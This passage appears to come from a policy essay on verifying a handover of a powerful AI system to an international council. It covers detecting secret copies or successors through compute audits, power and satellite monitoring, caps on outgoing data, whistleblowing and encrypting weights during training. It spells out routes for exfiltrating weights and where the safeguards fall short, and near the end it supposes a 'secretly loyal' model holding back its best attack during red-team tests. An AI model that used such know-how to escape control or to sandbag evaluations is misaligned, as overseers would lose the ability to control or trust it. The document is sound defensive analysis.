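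Training a successor in secret is much harder. By the earlier estimate, 100 GPUs could reach the draft treaty's strict limit, 10^24 calculations, in about 100 days. A run a hundred times larger, closer to the scale of leading models, would take the same GPUs about 27 years. Better training methods reduce the number of calculations needed, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research and check compliance partly by interviewing researchers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

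In a handover, however, the main system may be able to do the research itself. The project could order it to train a successor inside the sealed building, using commands that the enforcement model approves. The terms should therefore make any successor part of the handover.

Inside a known building, verifiers can compare the available computing time with the declared work. The 2,000 accelerators provide 48,000 accelerator-hours a day. If the declared work accounts for only 45,600, the missing 5% equals 100 accelerators running all day. Power meters give an independent estimate, but a 5% error could hide those 100. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that measuring a whole building's power draw doesn't work if the building also houses other power-hungry computing. To catch secret work disguised as declared work, verifiers would need the network taps and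 repeated computations described earlier.

### Power use and satellite images

A very large data center is hard to power secretly. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 150 megawatts, including supporting equipment. Harack and colleagues suggest comparing electricity grid data with the list of declared sites. But states may refuse to share detailed grid data, and a site with its own generators might not appear in it.

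At the same rate, 100 H100s would need only about 150 kilowatts. A 12-meter capsule of servers that Microsoft ran on the seabed off Scotland from 2018 to 2020 drew 240 kilowatts. Grid data and satellite images probably wouldn't distinguish such a small site from an ordinary business.

Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could hide a 100,000-chip cluster under the sea. A modest current would dilute the heat until satellites couldn't detect it, and listening devices would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometers to detect the site. Satellites are most useful during construction, because there are few ships to watch. Only about 60 can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the power cables. Satellites would miss a site finished before monitoring began. Mines and ordinary-looking industrial buildings are easier hiding places, according to the paper, partly because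 staff can reach the machines for repairs.

Repairs are the main obstacle to running a secret copy underwater. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 GPUs, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 100 would have about one every three weeks, so a secret copy would need few repair visits.

### Limiting outgoing data

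The easiest way to make a copy is to send the weights over the building's network connection. Suppose the main system has 2 trillion weights, stored at one byte each. The file is then 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Dividing by the speed of the connection gives the time a copy takes:

| Maximum outgoing speed | Time to send the weights |
|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
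| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5 years |
| 10 kilobits per second | 51 years |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models from the most capable states, calls for hardware that caps outgoing data. The cap limits how much can be stolen even if nobody detects the theft. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its connections. The cable itself can serve as the cap because, as Gloria Z notes, its physical bandwidth limits how much data can leave even if someone violates the security rules. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Anthropic already limits outgoing data.

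At 100 kilobits per second, the main system could still send about 2,000 English words every second, and more if it compressed them, since text generally compresses better than weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping data-heavy work inside the protected area and removing the model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave. Their method depends on the weights being much larger than the output people need. If the main system ran thousands of factories, it might have to send 2 terabytes of legitimate instructions every week, and a cap that allowed this would also let the weights out.

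The cap has to cover all the connections together, for as long as the mechanism lasts. Over ten years, 100 kilobits per second is enough to send almost two copies of the weights. A thief could also shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely. The cap would not stop smaller secrets from being sent out. Sending 10 megabytes of training code would take about 13 minutes, and the code might help the project build a successor elsewhere. The main system's answers would leave the building as ordinary output, and the project could train another model to imitate them.

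### Carrying a copy out

Someone could carry a copy of the weights out on a 2-terabyte drive that fits in a pocket. The draft standard requires people in the most sensitive areas to work in pairs, bans wireless devices there, and uses double-door entrances that stop one person from slipping in behind another. Files too large for the capped connection leave on encrypted drives. These rules are meant to protect a company's models from spies, and the company's own security chief can approve the site. In a handover, the project itself is suspected of taking a copy, so guards who answer to the verifiers need to search people and control the drives. Staff should destroy failed storage devices inside the building while inspectors watch, because the devices may still contain weights.

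Even so, guards can't find a drive that left before they arrived.

### What staff can reveal

People may know about a copy that no instrument can detect. Baker and colleagues recommend letting employees see, in confidence, what their employer has told the verifiers, so that they can recognize a false statement. Regular in-person meetings would make it harder for the project to silence them, and rewards and anonymous reporting could encourage them to speak. If the project is a government, its whistleblower laws may offer little protection, so other states may have to take in whistleblowers and their families. Interviews can also expose people who don't intend to confess, because a group of liars has to keep its story consistent.

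The absence of reports is stronger evidence against a violation when more people would have known about it. Suppose each person who knows of a violation has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. If 100 people know about a secret data center, there is an 87% chance that at least one reports it. If only five people know about a copied file, the chance is 10%. Verifiers who initially saw a 50% chance of cheating could, if nobody reported anything, lower their estimate to 12% for a violation involving 100 people, but only to 47% for one involving five. A project that picked its most loyal staff would reduce the chance of a report further.

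Automation also reduces the number of witnesses. The technical papers for two leading models of 2023, GPT-4 and Gemini, listed 287 and 1,254 contributors. A project whose AI does most of the work might need far fewer people. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AIs that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone at the project could remove that training, but that person would then be another potential witness.

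Inspectors have to confirm any report, since a rival might invent one. If a whistleblower names a building, inspectors can search it without notice. If the whistleblower claims to have a copy of the weights, auditors can choose random positions in the file and ask for the numbers stored there. Correct answers would mean the whistleblower either has access to a copy or has a helper inside the sealed building.

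### Encrypting a model as it is created

For a model that doesn't exist yet, Harack and colleagues describe a way to keep the project from using its own copy until the verifiers agree:

1. Before training, the project and the verifiers each give the training hardware an encryption key and keep the matching decryption key.
2. Whenever weights leave the group of chips doing the training, the hardware encrypts them with both keys.
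3. The encrypted file goes to a neutral data center, which tests the model without showing the verifiers its weights.
4. If the model passes, the verifiers release their decryption key and the project can use its copy.

The project can copy the encrypted file freely, but the copies are useless without the verifiers' key. It also has a strong reason to cooperate, because it has paid for a model it can't yet use.

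In a handover, step 4 would itself create an uncontrolled copy. The verifiers should instead release their key only to the locked chips in the sealed building, and split it among several holders so that no single verifier can block access to the model to extract concessions.

The method is only as secure as the hardware. Large training runs often restart from a checkpoint, so the chips must be able to decrypt checkpoints internally. An owner who extracted the chips' keys could decrypt them too. The hardware also has to tell weights apart from the model's ordinary answers, which it must send out in readable form. It can't stop someone from leaking the weights through a hidden channel or training another model to imitate the answers.

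The hardware also has to encrypt every checkpoint saved during training, starting with the first. Suppose a training run has 100,000 steps and saves a checkpoint every 1,000. If encryption begins only with the finished model, the project may already have a readable checkpoint from step 99,000, which has had 99% of the training and is probably almost as capable. As with keys, nobody could prove that the project had deleted every copy. Encrypting every checkpoint is still not enough if the run starts from a capable base model that the project already holds, because fine-tuning a copy of that model elsewhere takes relatively little computing power.

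The main system in the hypothetical case already exists, so this method can't recover copies the project made earlier. The method could protect a successor, and an old copy would lose value as successors improved.

### How much a second copy matters

A second copy is less dangerous if the handover transfers more than the model. Suppose the council takes over all 2,000 accelerators and the project secretly keeps another 100. The council can do about 20 times as much work as the project with the same system, and can use some of that capacity to search for the copy and strengthen its defenses. If it also controls the chip factories and power supply, it can more easily stop the project from expanding. With legal authority, it could freeze the project's money and prosecute anyone who ran the copy.

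These advantages matter less if 100 accelerators are enough to regain decisive power. A copy that could break into the council's data center or take over automated weapons wouldn't need to match the council's total output. One success might be enough, while the council would have to defend everything. The project would also know the weaknesses of any systems it had built for the government. And if the council couldn't start its own system, perhaps because key holders had lost their shares, the project's copy might be the only one running.

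The parties can test this before the handover. Under supervision, the main system could use 100 accelerators to attack realistic replicas of the council's data center, power grid and weapons controls, and engineers could fix the weaknesses it found. These exercises should happen while the other parties still have leverage, because postponing the handover for repairs would leave the project in control. A secretly loyal system might hold back its best attack, so models from other developers should try too.
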